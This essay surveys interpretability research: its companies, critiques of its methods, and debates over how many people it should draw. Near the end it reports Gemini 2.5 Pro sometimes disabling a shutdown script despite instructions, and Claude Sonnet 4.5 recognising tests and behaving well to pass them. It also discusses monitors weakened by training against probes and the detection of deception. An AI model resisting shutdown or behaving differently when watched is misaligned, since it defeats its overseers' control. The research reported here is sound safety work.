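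The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes Altman's particular interest in Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire. In a 26,000-word post, Cammarata re-examined a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, and that much of the apparent tangle in neural networks may come from similar misreadings.

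*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes one researcher who called the post a major moment in scientific history, but Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models, and worried that the post would mislead the public.

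Goodfire has shown that investors will fund interpretability research. It is less clear whether customers will pay enough to sustain it, since the announcement of the company's largest funding round lists partners but no revenue figures.

### Smaller companies

Jessica Rumbelow started Leap Laboratories in 2023 after taking part in MATS, where she and Matthew Watkins found "glitch tokens", odd strings that made GPT models behave strangely. Leap later turned to finding patterns in scientific data. Tilde, a San Francisco start-up, worked on a narrow task that somebody wanted done, stopping a model from using a certain kind of code when writing software tests. It reported in late 2024 that sparse autoencoder features could do this with less damage to the model's other work than rival methods.

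Martian, whose main business is choosing the best language model for each request, also hired interpretability researchers. Philip Quirke, who had worked in IT and had no AI experience, became research lead there by way of Apart Research. He produced five papers and won $90,000 in grants, according to *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI*. Apart chose him as a success story for a funding appeal, so his path was probably unusual.

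### Three ways of working inside OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work on its premises, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One was METR. The other three began with interpretability, and their terms show how differently they now operate:

| | Legal form | Work at OpenAI | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Six people for four months, looking for attempts to subvert safeguards | Two reports |
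| Transluce | Nonprofit | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | Company | Examining models' internals during training | Findings as the work progresses |

OpenAI's staff are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Of the three assignments, only Goodfire's is mainly about interpretability.

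Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove confidential details from the report. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but every outside evaluator still depends on the company it evaluates for access.

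### How many jobs there were

Nobody has counted the interpretability jobs these organisations created, or compared them with the number of people trained. The available figures suggest that the nonprofits could employ only a small share of those people. In the winter of 2023 to 2024, the equivalent of about 28 MATS scholars worked on interpretability. In May 2024, Apollo employed 15 people across all its work, and five researchers wrote its paper on parameter decomposition.

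Money limited these organisations more clearly than a lack of applicants did. Apollo lost some candidates to industry because it could not make offers quickly enough or match their expected salaries. Goodfire's last funding round alone would cover 600 years of one person's salary at $250,000 a year, the top of Apollo's 2023 range, though much of the money will go on computing.

Companies did not necessarily want beginners. Goodfire says its team comes from leading AI companies and top research universities, although it also started a fellowship for interpretability research. The route to a large AI company could be long. Heimersheim, who had a doctorate in astronomy, joined MATS in 2022 and then worked at two nonprofits before reaching DeepMind. People often worked at the new organisations between training and a job at a large AI company, so counting each move as a new job would exaggerate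 how many people these organisations took on.

### Whether interpretability should be a business

The best argument for companies is that they can afford people and computers that donors would not pay for. They also have customers, who notice when a method doesn't work. A customer trying to fix a chatbot would have asked much sooner than researchers did whether sparse autoencoders worked better than a simple probe. If the largest AI companies can buy good tools for finding faults in their models, they may use them more readily than they would follow a nonprofit's recommendations.

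The main objection is that the same tools can make AI more capable. Apollo's founders admitted in 2023 that good interpretability research might eventually do so, but judged current work strongly positive for safety. Goodfire openly offers a better way to train models. A model that hallucinates less is safer to rely on and easier to sell. Goodfire's research from June 2026 includes a method for detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested, and a study of why larger models learn more, which any developer could use to build a more capable model.

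A defender could reply that large developers have their own training experts and would make most of these improvements anyway. Goodfire's published results give this view some support, since so far they mostly correct particular faults. But the company says it wants to change how developers train models in general, and the reply becomes weaker if it succeeds. If that made training much more efficient, developers would reach dangerous abilities sooner, and the benefit to safety would depend on whether they also used the tools to look for problems they would rather not find.

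Selling better training also creates a conflict with monitoring. Training a model against a probe may make that probe less reliable as a warning sign, as in the hallucination example. One safeguard is to keep some probes out of training and use them only for checking. The developer then gives up a possible improvement to its product, so a supplier paid for better models has less reason to insist on this safeguard than an evaluator paid to find faults.

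## How sound the newcomers' research was

Since early 2023, critics have questioned the quality of the research behind tools that companies such as Goodfire now sell. Their main complaints were that researchers in the new community repeated earlier work without knowing it, compared their methods with weak alternatives or none, relied on hand-picked examples, and made claims about causes that their experiments didn't support.

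All four complaints are partly right. But they apply to leading teams at least as much as to beginners, and people in training programs exposed two of the most serious technical problems.

### Repeating earlier work

Stephen Casper, who later set the challenges that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn solved at a hackathon, wrote the fullest early criticism in a series of 12 forum posts. In *EIS V: Blind Spots In AI Safety Interpretability Research* (Casper, 2023), he wrote that interpretability researchers in the AI safety community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of work. He described the community as a small group with close personal ties that met mostly on the AI Alignment Forum. He had often heard its members advise junior researchers to start a project rather than spend much time reading the literature. The community had produced a significant part of the work in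 only four of the 21 subsections of an interpretability survey that Casper had co-written.

Casper's longest example was superposition. Machine learning researchers had studied "entangled" representations since at least 2012, and a 2016 paper had used the term "superposition" for the way a word's several meanings share one vector. *Zoom In* mentioned the research on entanglement without citing any of it. He also argued that finding a deceptive model is almost the same technical problem as finding a trojan, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model through its training data.

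The superposition example is only partly convincing. Research on entanglement usually tries to give each underlying factor its own dimension, and rotating the activation space is sometimes enough to do this. But Elhage and colleagues analysed a case in 2022 with five features and only two dimensions, where no rotation can give each feature its own dimension. Casper himself thought their paper dealt much more thoroughly with earlier work.

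One of his readers added another example, pointing out that Redwood's causal scrubbing resembled methods that Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts had been publishing since 2020. Another thought "reinventing" was far too strong for some of the cases. A third objected that deception depends on how a model reasons, which makes it a less clearly defined target than a trojan.

Saphra and Wiegreffe collected similar complaints that academic language researchers had made on social media. In 2023 Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". The same year, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's representations. He called it important but said it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years, including direct precedents and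 better baselines.

The newcomers ignored older research that could have helped them find a problem with their methods sooner. In 2018 and 2019, language researchers found that poorly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. In 2025 the newer community found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which got about the same quality scores on random models as on trained ones. To anyone who remembered the dispute over probes, comparing random and trained models would have been an obvious test to run in 2023.

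### Weak comparisons and hand-picked examples

Casper also thought researchers judged interpretability methods too leniently because they rarely compared them with simpler methods. One example was feature visualisation, which generates an artificial image that strongly activates a neuron. Researchers sometimes confirmed what such an image meant by looking at real photographs that activated the same neuron, so Casper asked why they didn't just use the photographs. In a 2020 experiment by Borowski and colleagues, real photographs helped people predict a neuron's responses better than generated images did.

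A commenter replied that the photographs that activate a neuron can look alike, and that a generated image can show which aspect of them the neuron responds to. Casper agreed that generated images could usefully supplement photographs, but still wanted stricter tests on practical tasks and less reliance on intuition. One such test would show some people only photographs and others both photographs and generated images.

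Orgad, Barez and colleagues still list weak comparisons among the field's main problems in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026). They note that many papers don't compare a method with the alternatives or check whether it works on other models, datasets and tasks. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known case, because they did worse than prompting and simple probes once researchers compared them. Such checks have since become more common. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, including Neel Nanda, found that simple baselines are competitive for model diffing, which means finding out how two versions of a model differ.

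Hand-picked examples are a problem because a large network contains so many parts that some will look meaningful by chance. Suppose a researcher tests each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads for a link with some behaviour and accepts any result that would occur by chance one time in 20. Even if no head is linked to the behaviour, about seven will pass (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/144, or about 0.00035.

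Casper complained that *Zoom In* presented a few circuits out of a vast number of possible ones without any such correction. He had the same worry about tasks, because researchers rarely explained why they had chosen one and readers couldn't tell how many others they had tried without success. But he considered the work on curve detectors and on modular addition thorough enough to leave little room for doubt, and he praised the ablation tests in the study of indirect objects.

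A careful result may still describe only one network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in training. When a researcher finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, usually nobody knows whether GPT-2 medium has it too, or whether it would appear again after training from a different random start. They cite one exception from 2024, in which Tigges and colleagues followed circuits across model sizes and training checkpoints and found that the general mechanisms stayed the same while the components carrying them out changed.

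Results can also depend on the text a researcher uses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers had found using chat conversations. The feature did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole activation, such as the output of one attention head. A more precise version replaces only the part of it that lies along one direction. If h is the activation in the current run, h′ is the activation from another run, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

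h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that patching a model's activations along a direction v can change its answer as expected even when the model doesn't store the relevant information along v. The patch may instead work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

A network with three activations shows how. It receives a number x and computes h = (x, 0, x). Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The output comes entirely from the third activation. The first also contains x, but isn't used to compute the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

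Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from a run on x = 5, always leaving the third one alone:

| What the researcher patches | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first activation | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second activation | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both of them completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch produces exactly the output for x = 5, even though the pathway that the network really uses still contains a 1. The patch takes the difference between the two runs in the unread first activation and adds half of it to the second. This raises the second activation to 2, a value it never has in ordinary use, which changes the output. The matching output therefore makes it seem, wrongly, that the network stores x in this direction.

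Researchers can easily find such directions by accident because they often have a computer search for whichever direction changes the answer most. MLP layers offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix maps their activations to the 768 numbers of the residual stream. At least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons therefore have no effect on the rest of the model. Any of these that varies with the input can serve as the unread activation.

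Makelov and his co-authors found a real case in the indirect object task. Patching one direction in an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers changed which name the model gave the higher probability, although patching the whole layer had little effect. It is suspicious when patching part of an activation has more effect than patching all of it, and the fourth and fifth rows of the table show the same pattern. They also described a direction that held up, in the residual stream, where earlier work on the circuit had given them reason to look.

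Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed the best-known method of searching for these directions, published a reply in January 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad and would reject some explanations that everyone considers good. They also attributed the examples to how Makelov's team had trained and tested its directions. But they thought the paper had moved the field forward.

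The objection to the definition has some merit. A network doesn't have to keep information out of directions that no later component reads, so even a genuine feature may lie partly along them, and finding an unread part doesn't prove that a direction is false. But the original inference still fails, because the three-number network shows that a patch can work perfectly on a direction the network never uses. A researcher needs other evidence, such as results from patching the whole activation or from tracing which later components read the direction.

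### Scores that depend on the test

Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness by disabling everything outside it and seeing how much of the model's performance remains. In *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores were very sensitive to details that had seemed unimportant.

One such detail is what to put in place of the disabled parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's logit difference is 4. The circuit provides 3 of this, and a head outside the circuit provides the other 1. That head's contribution averages 0.5 over similar sentences and is −1 when the two names swap roles. The same circuit then gets three different scores:

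| Replacement for the head's output | Remaining logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Its average over similar sentences | 3.5 | 88% |
| Zero | 3 | 75% |
| Its output with the names swapped | 2 | 50% |

These scores are all correct, because each replacement tests something slightly different. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing it with zero removes that shared information too, so the circuit has to do more by itself.

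Researchers also have to decide whether to disable whole heads or only particular connections between them, and whether to do so at every token or only where the circuit should be inactive. Averaging across prompts can hide errors. If a circuit reaches 175 per cent of the model's logit difference on one prompt and 25 per cent on another of equal weight, its average is a perfect 100 per cent, although it copies the model badly on both.

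The 87 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect object circuit therefore depends on both the circuit and their method. Another group can't fairly claim a better circuit just because it scored 90 per cent with a different replacement. Miller and his co-authors recommended that researchers state more precisely what they claim a circuit does, and released software that can run many versions of the test.

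### Several explanations for the same network

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in more than one place.

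The function "exactly one of a and b is true" shows how this can happen. One part of a network might compute "a or b, but not both", and another might compute "a without b, or b without a". If either part alone is enough to produce the answer, a researcher who finds only the first and a researcher who finds only the second will both get perfect faithfulness scores, but they will disagree about the steps inside. The first explanation includes a neuron that is active when both inputs are true, which the second doesn't need.

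Larger models have the same problem when two properties always occur together. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mentions no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes this model choose the masculine Spanish word "el" could represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, but if it represents "male", the model may just be following the sentence. Sentences like those in the training data can't show which one it represents, but sentences about female doctors or male teachers could.

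Lee and colleagues list this underdetermination as one of three common faults in causal claims. The second is that changing a feature often affects several behaviours, which leaves its role unclear. The third is that the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one.

Méloux and his co-authors asked whether an explanation has to be unique. Two explanations that make the same predictions may be equally good for someone who only wants to predict or control a model. Having several explanations is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to prove that a model isn't deceiving its developers, since a reassuring explanation of its behaviour might be only one of several that fit.

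### Whether inexperience was to blame

Beginners were not the main target of these criticisms. Casper's examples of repeated work came largely from Olah and his colleagues at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Belinkov criticised a paper co-written by Hendrycks, who had a doctorate in computer science. University researchers chose the misleading labels in the first Othello study. Academic language researchers had also made mistakes with probes before the new community existed.

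Newcomers also found some of the most important flaws in existing methods. Makelov and Lange did their work on misleading patches as MATS scholars, with Nanda as their mentor. Miller listed MATS as his affiliation in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The study of feature absorption came from LASR Labs. Checking someone else's method suits a newcomer fairly well, because the question is already clear and the code is often public.

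These examples don't show that the average newcomer's work was sound. They are some of the best projects from selective programs, and all had experienced people involved. An unsupervised first project was probably much weaker. Casper's complaint about reading also suggests how inexperience could make a senior researcher's bad advice more harmful. If a senior researcher who knows the literature tells a junior one not to worry about it, the junior researcher has no way of recognising an old idea.

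Where people published is a poor guide to quality. Saphra and Wiegreffe, two well-informed readers, think the community's forum posts often use much the same methods as papers at ACL, the main language research conference, though this is their opinion rather than a measurement. Orgad and colleagues report that at a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. The figure reflects usefulness, the workshop's theme, rather than correctness.

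For a fair comparison, reviewers would assess a random sample of forum posts, workshop papers and conference papers without knowing where each had appeared. They would check whether each used proper baselines, repeated its runs and made claims that went beyond the evidence. Repeating the main experiment from each would be better, but would take much more work.

### Benchmarks, statistics and scepticism

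One remedy is to test competing methods on the same problems. In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which has four tasks and five models. One part tests methods that find circuits, and another those that find where a model stores a particular variable. Orgad and colleagues note that researchers previously had no common way to compare methods of either kind.

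In the benchmark's part on variables, the best results came from the same kind of trained search for directions that Makelov's team had criticised. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. The result supports the search method but doesn't settle the earlier dispute, because the benchmark rewards directions that change the model's answers correctly, and a direction that works through an unused pathway might do that too.

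Researchers can also check claims about circuits with statistical tests. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi and colleagues turned three common claims into formal tests: that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is located there, and that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Those that researchers had built into a model passed, as they should, while those found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

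Replication is becoming easier because so much code is public, and replications have already changed the account of how neural networks do modular addition. Beginners can contribute replications too, since a failed one teaches them something and may be worth publishing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) goes further, calling for shared guidelines and continuous review by the community.

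Mentors have also tried to improve researchers' habits. By 2025 Nanda was telling beginners to assume their results were false by default, because research is hard and people can easily feel convinced of something that is wrong. He advised them to list other explanations for a result and design an experiment to distinguish between them. He said he often thought well of people who published careful negative results, and poorly of those who made their results look better than they were. He warned that repeating existing work was a common mistake and told beginners to search the literature first, with a language model's help.

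### What the critics of 2026 want

Three position papers from 2026 ask for broader changes. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For example, "this feature represents honesty" is hard to disprove, but anyone with the model could test the claim that removing the feature will make the model lie more often on a given set of 500 questions without making it worse at arithmetic. They think interpretability that met these standards could become a form of testing, because it could reveal models that give the right answer for a bad reason.

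Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should explain how training produced a model, not just describe the finished model. They propose three signs of progress, each harder than the last: predicting a property before training ends, intervening during training if it is heading toward a bad result, and eventually designing training to produce the properties researchers want. They warn that prediction alone doesn't prove understanding, since someone can fit a curve to past training runs without knowing why it has that shape.

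Orgad and colleagues propose judging research by whether it helps someone make a decision about a model that the person would not otherwise have made. They ask how specific the recommended action is and how well the researchers have tested it. They still leave room for exploratory work and count the original indirect object study as a useful example, although it recommended no action. For work that claims to be useful, they want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, and tests on large models and realistic data.

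They also argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding is real. That is often true, but misleading patches are an exception. In the three-number network, the false direction controls the output every time, but a researcher who concluded that the network uses it to compute its answer would be wrong. A field that rewarded only useful results could therefore collect many methods that work reliably but have incorrect explanations, and those methods might fail without warning when a model changed.

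Fazl Barez co-authored all three papers and led the survey that cites them together as a call for higher standards, so they are not independent signs of a consensus. But other researchers have separately reached similar conclusions. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a co-author of the reply to Makelov's team, called for deeper theoretical work to give the field solid foundations.

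Barez and colleagues suggest judging every method on the same five qualities: whether it identifies what really influenced the output, how much of the behaviour it explains, whether it gives the same result when repeated, whether its causal claims hold up when tested by intervention, and whether people can understand the explanation. Methods come with incompatible measures, so a researcher can often choose one that makes a new method look good. The qualities can also conflict; for example, a complete explanation of a large model may be too long for anyone to understand.

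## Whether too many people went into interpretability

In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety in France, argued on the Alignment Forum that interpretability was taking too large a share of the people entering AI safety. He had collected figures from ARENA and Apart's hackathons showing how many beginners chose it, and he partly blamed himself, because he had steered too many students towards the subject. He thought most of these people could reduce the risk from AI more by doing something else, even if interpretability experiments became more careful.

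### The case against

Nanda had published a list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer. Segerie rejected most of them, usually because he thought a simpler method would work better. For example, one of the 20 was predicting how future models will behave. But researchers discovered grokking by watching accuracy during training, and only later explained it with circuits. A simple copying test also shows when a model suddenly learns to repeat a sequence, even if the person running it doesn't know about induction heads.

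Segerie mainly criticised the hope that interpretability would catch deception. Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against a deceptive model, and Segerie put the field at level two. One popular plan was to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. Segerie thought this would fail even with a perfect list, because single features are rarely dangerous. A feature that responds to guns may only make a model good at recognising guns. Knowing the date and its location makes a model more useful, but this knowledge also helps it work out what situation it is in.

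There might also be no plan for interpretability to find. Segerie quoted Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but could still take the chance when it came.

Segerie preferred to read what models write, which he expected to be much easier than decoding their activations. He thought the first AI systems able to do serious harm would have to work through their plans in plain English. He put the probability at about 60 per cent, three times the estimate of Fabien Roger, who had proposed the idea. He also wanted more people to work on governance, tests of dangerous capabilities and explaining the risks to the public. He still wanted some researchers to work on interpretability, and he was less sure that too many *senior* people did.

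*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 post by plex, suggests why the imbalance might not correct itself. The space race took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget at its peak. plex links this spending to its military value, since landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The scientists could still tell themselves they were working for science. Similarly, plex argues, AI companies have reason to favour safety research that also improves their products, and idealistic people follow the salaries and prestige. Because almost anyone can imagine a good use for their work, plex advises researchers to ask who will cite it.

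The post's historical evidence is weaker than it implies. One commenter pointed out that less than half of Apollo's budget went on launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to adapt military rockets rather than the military adapting NASA's. Others doubted that companies paid for interpretability because it was profitable, since training on human feedback had been much more useful to them. They attributed interpretability's popularity to clear projects and quick feedback, which much other research on controlling very capable AI doesn't offer.

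If that explanation is right, the companies are not to blame, but the field is still open to criticism, since the problems that are easiest to study may not be the ones that matter. Another commenter thought many beginners chose interpretability because it also prepared them for well-paid jobs in ordinary machine learning. In a later review of the post, plex mostly stood by the main claim and acknowledged that commenters had raised other reasons for interpretability's dominance.

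Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that complex systems are hard to explain in terms of their parts. A weather forecaster can predict a storm without following each molecule of air, and a complete list of the molecules would not help anyone understand the storm. If large models are like this, adding researchers would not solve the problem, because a full account of a model's parts would be too long for a person to grasp, and any version short enough to grasp would leave out things that matter.

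### The defence

Richard Ngo wrote one of the most prominent replies to Segerie. He thought it was a mistake to judge new science by its foreseeable uses. Nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo looked for deep problems with surprising phenomena and quick feedback, and thought interpretability had all of these.

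Segerie answered that this argument proved too much, and that the only way to choose between research directions was to examine each in detail. But the two largely agreed on the narrower question of whether too many people were going into interpretability. Ngo wrote that, going by Segerie's figures for junior researchers' projects, people were probably overweighting it.

A third participant in the discussion shared Ngo's wish for basic understanding but thought mathematical theories of deep learning were a more direct and more neglected way to get it. The theory he had in mind assumes that what individual neurons compute hardly changes during training. Othello-GPT is a problem for this theory because it has neurons that track the board, which a network with random weights would almost never have. Defenders of interpretability could fairly reply that experiments had revealed something no one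 would have expected from the theory.

Christopher Potts gives examples of unplanned benefits in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way of seeing what an image classifier responds to, then used it to find a better classifier than any before it. More recently, the discovery of "register tokens" led to better vision transformers. These cases support Ngo's argument about basic science, but they are an awkward defence of *safety* research because both advances made AI more capable, which is what plex was worried about.

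Defenders also point out that the field is small. Even in 2025, papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" made up only about 5 in every 1,000 at the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied. This is a good reply to the claim that AI research as a whole puts too much effort into interpretability, but Segerie was writing about people who already wanted to work on AI safety. MATS put that group at roughly 500 technical researchers in early 2024, and a couple of hundred interpretability researchers would be a large part of it.

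Dario Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the field needed more people quickly. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so the tools might come too late. The same dates could support the opposite conclusion, because if a method needs ten years and there are only two, a newcomer may do better to work on something nearly ready.

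### What one more researcher adds

People who agree about the value of interpretability as a whole can still disagree about where the next recruit should go. Shallow Review (2025), a survey of technical AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. These are rough guesses, and some people, such as Lee Sharkey, are listed under both.

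A simple model shows why the size of a field matters. Suppose that every doubling of an area's staff is worth the same amount. One more person then adds

k / n

where k is the importance of the area and n is the number of people already in it. Taking the middle of each range, n is 150 for reverse engineering and 45 for pragmatic interpretability. The next person would add more to reverse engineering only if it were more than 150/45 ≈ 3.3 times as important. Someone who thought it was *twice* as important should still send the next recruit to the smaller area.

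In the model, each recruit adds less than the one before, but this isn't always true of a young field. Early users of TransformerLens reported bugs and contributed code that helped later users. For a time, perhaps in 2022 and 2023, each new person may have made the others more productive.

A deeper disagreement was about whether partial success is worth anything. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* opens with the position of a sceptic who thought that existing explanations accounted for so little of models' performance that ambitious success was far away. Some critics also believed that the field would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. If they were right, each additional researcher adds a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

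By July 2025 Nanda's hopes were more modest. In Wiblin's summary, he hoped that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be enough to muddle through, with other methods filling the gaps. If this is right, a researcher can contribute something useful before the whole problem is solved, though a beginner could also contribute to those other methods.

### What entrants would otherwise have done

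Recruiting someone into interpretability takes very little away from other AI safety work if that person would otherwise have gone into finance, as one ARENA organiser might have. When MATS asked its scholars what they would have done without the program, more expected to do alignment research anyway than to take an unrelated technology job. But MATS didn't publish the answers separately for interpretability, so they give only a rough idea of how many interpretability researchers would otherwise have done other safety work.

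Segerie partly agreed with this point. He called interpretability a "honeypot" that was very good at attracting technical people, but thought most of them should then move on to other work unless they were unusually suited to interpretability.

Recruits also use mentors' time, stipends and office space, regardless of what they would otherwise have done. The organisers' choices matter more than the beginners' in how these resources are used. MATS could have given some of its funded interpretability places to people working on evaluations or governance, who might also have come from outside the field. Its later decision to cut interpretability's share fits this reasoning.

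Segerie thought the competition also hurt people who didn't get in, because many applicants to the most sought-after interpretability mentors worked hard, were disappointed and lost their motivation. A less crowded subject might have kept some of them, but nobody has tracked the ones who gave up.

### How easily people moved on

Having too many people in one subject is a smaller problem if they can leave for something better, and several interpretability researchers did. Lawrence Chan went on to test models for dangerous abilities, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt moved to AI control, and Apollo Research, under Marius Hobbhahn, came to focus on scheming, monitoring and governance.

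In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a general case for this kind of move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), arguing that interpretability researchers have skills that other safety work needs. They know how to work with activations, and they have practice at investigating one strange behaviour until they can explain it. They are also used to testing several explanations when nobody knows the right answer. Designing a good patching experiment, for example, is similar to choosing the smallest change to a prompt that would show why a model did something.

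These examples come from people whose later work is easy to find, and nobody has surveyed those who left interpretability. Researchers who change subjects may also keep their old habits. Nanda and his co-authors noticed a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including themselves, towards sophisticated methods that are satisfying to work on. Someone who has spent two years improving sparse autoencoders may look for new problems to use them on. And if interpretability skills transfer easily to other safety research, they also transfer to commercial AI development, though it is unknown how many people made that move.

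### Whether safety needs access to internals

Nanda and his co-authors describe two investigations that bear on Segerie's claim that other methods would usually work better.

In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems when it learned that asking for the next one would cause it to shut down before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The team didn't need to look at the model's activations to investigate. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

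The second case had the opposite result. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it and found that its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for this recognition and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. More realistic tests would have been difficult to write, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model.

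Subtracting the vector could have *caused* some of the bad behaviour if the vector also contained something related to misalignment. Nanda and his co-authors don't think this happened, but they say it is important to check.

So at least one task before a major release required access to a model's internals. The best steering vector for it came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, so the task needed little of what the field had spent the previous two years building. A small team with a simple method and access to the right model contributed more to this task than hundreds of papers on better dictionaries.

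### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

DeepMind's team used the Claude case to explain why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Progress on ambitious work had disappointed the team, including its own year of research on sparse autoencoders. Backup components made experiments hard to interpret. Newer models also reason at length, use tools and choose their words partly at random, so there was far more to explain than in a single prediction by GPT-2. But these models had also begun to behave in worrying ways that earlier researchers could only imagine, so the team now had real examples to study.

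Under the new approach, a project starts with a goal that matters for safety, which the team calls a North Star, and a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on today's models. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI, the proxy task might be an exercise like Anthropic's, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning. They can still follow their curiosity, but the team suggests a time limit, ideally about two weeks, after which they look for an objective test of what they found.

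In one such project, two MATS scholars, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model's predictions with those of its base model. The two mostly agreed but differed sharply at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider something. When the scholars supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well, which suggested that it could already backtrack but was bad at picking when to do so.

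An experiment tested the idea by letting the base model write the answers and using the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. A steering vector then made the base model backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage over the base model. The experiment explains only one part of what training does, but anyone can check whether the hybrid gets more answers right than the base model alone.

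Newcomers had learned the subject by studying toy models and GPT-2 small. Under its new approach, the team doesn't include either among the settings where it expects exploration to be productive, because findings about them may not carry over to the best models. Projects on them now need a particularly convincing link to safety. Modular addition and indirect objects may still be good exercises, but a beginner who goes on to study similar problems is doing work that one of the largest teams has moved away from.

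Nanda and his co-authors argued that the *next* researcher would probably do more good with a practical task. They did not claim that ambitious work was worthless or should stop. They found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering was overcrowded, because most people in the field seemed to be following their curiosity and it wasn't clear how many were aiming at a complete explanation.

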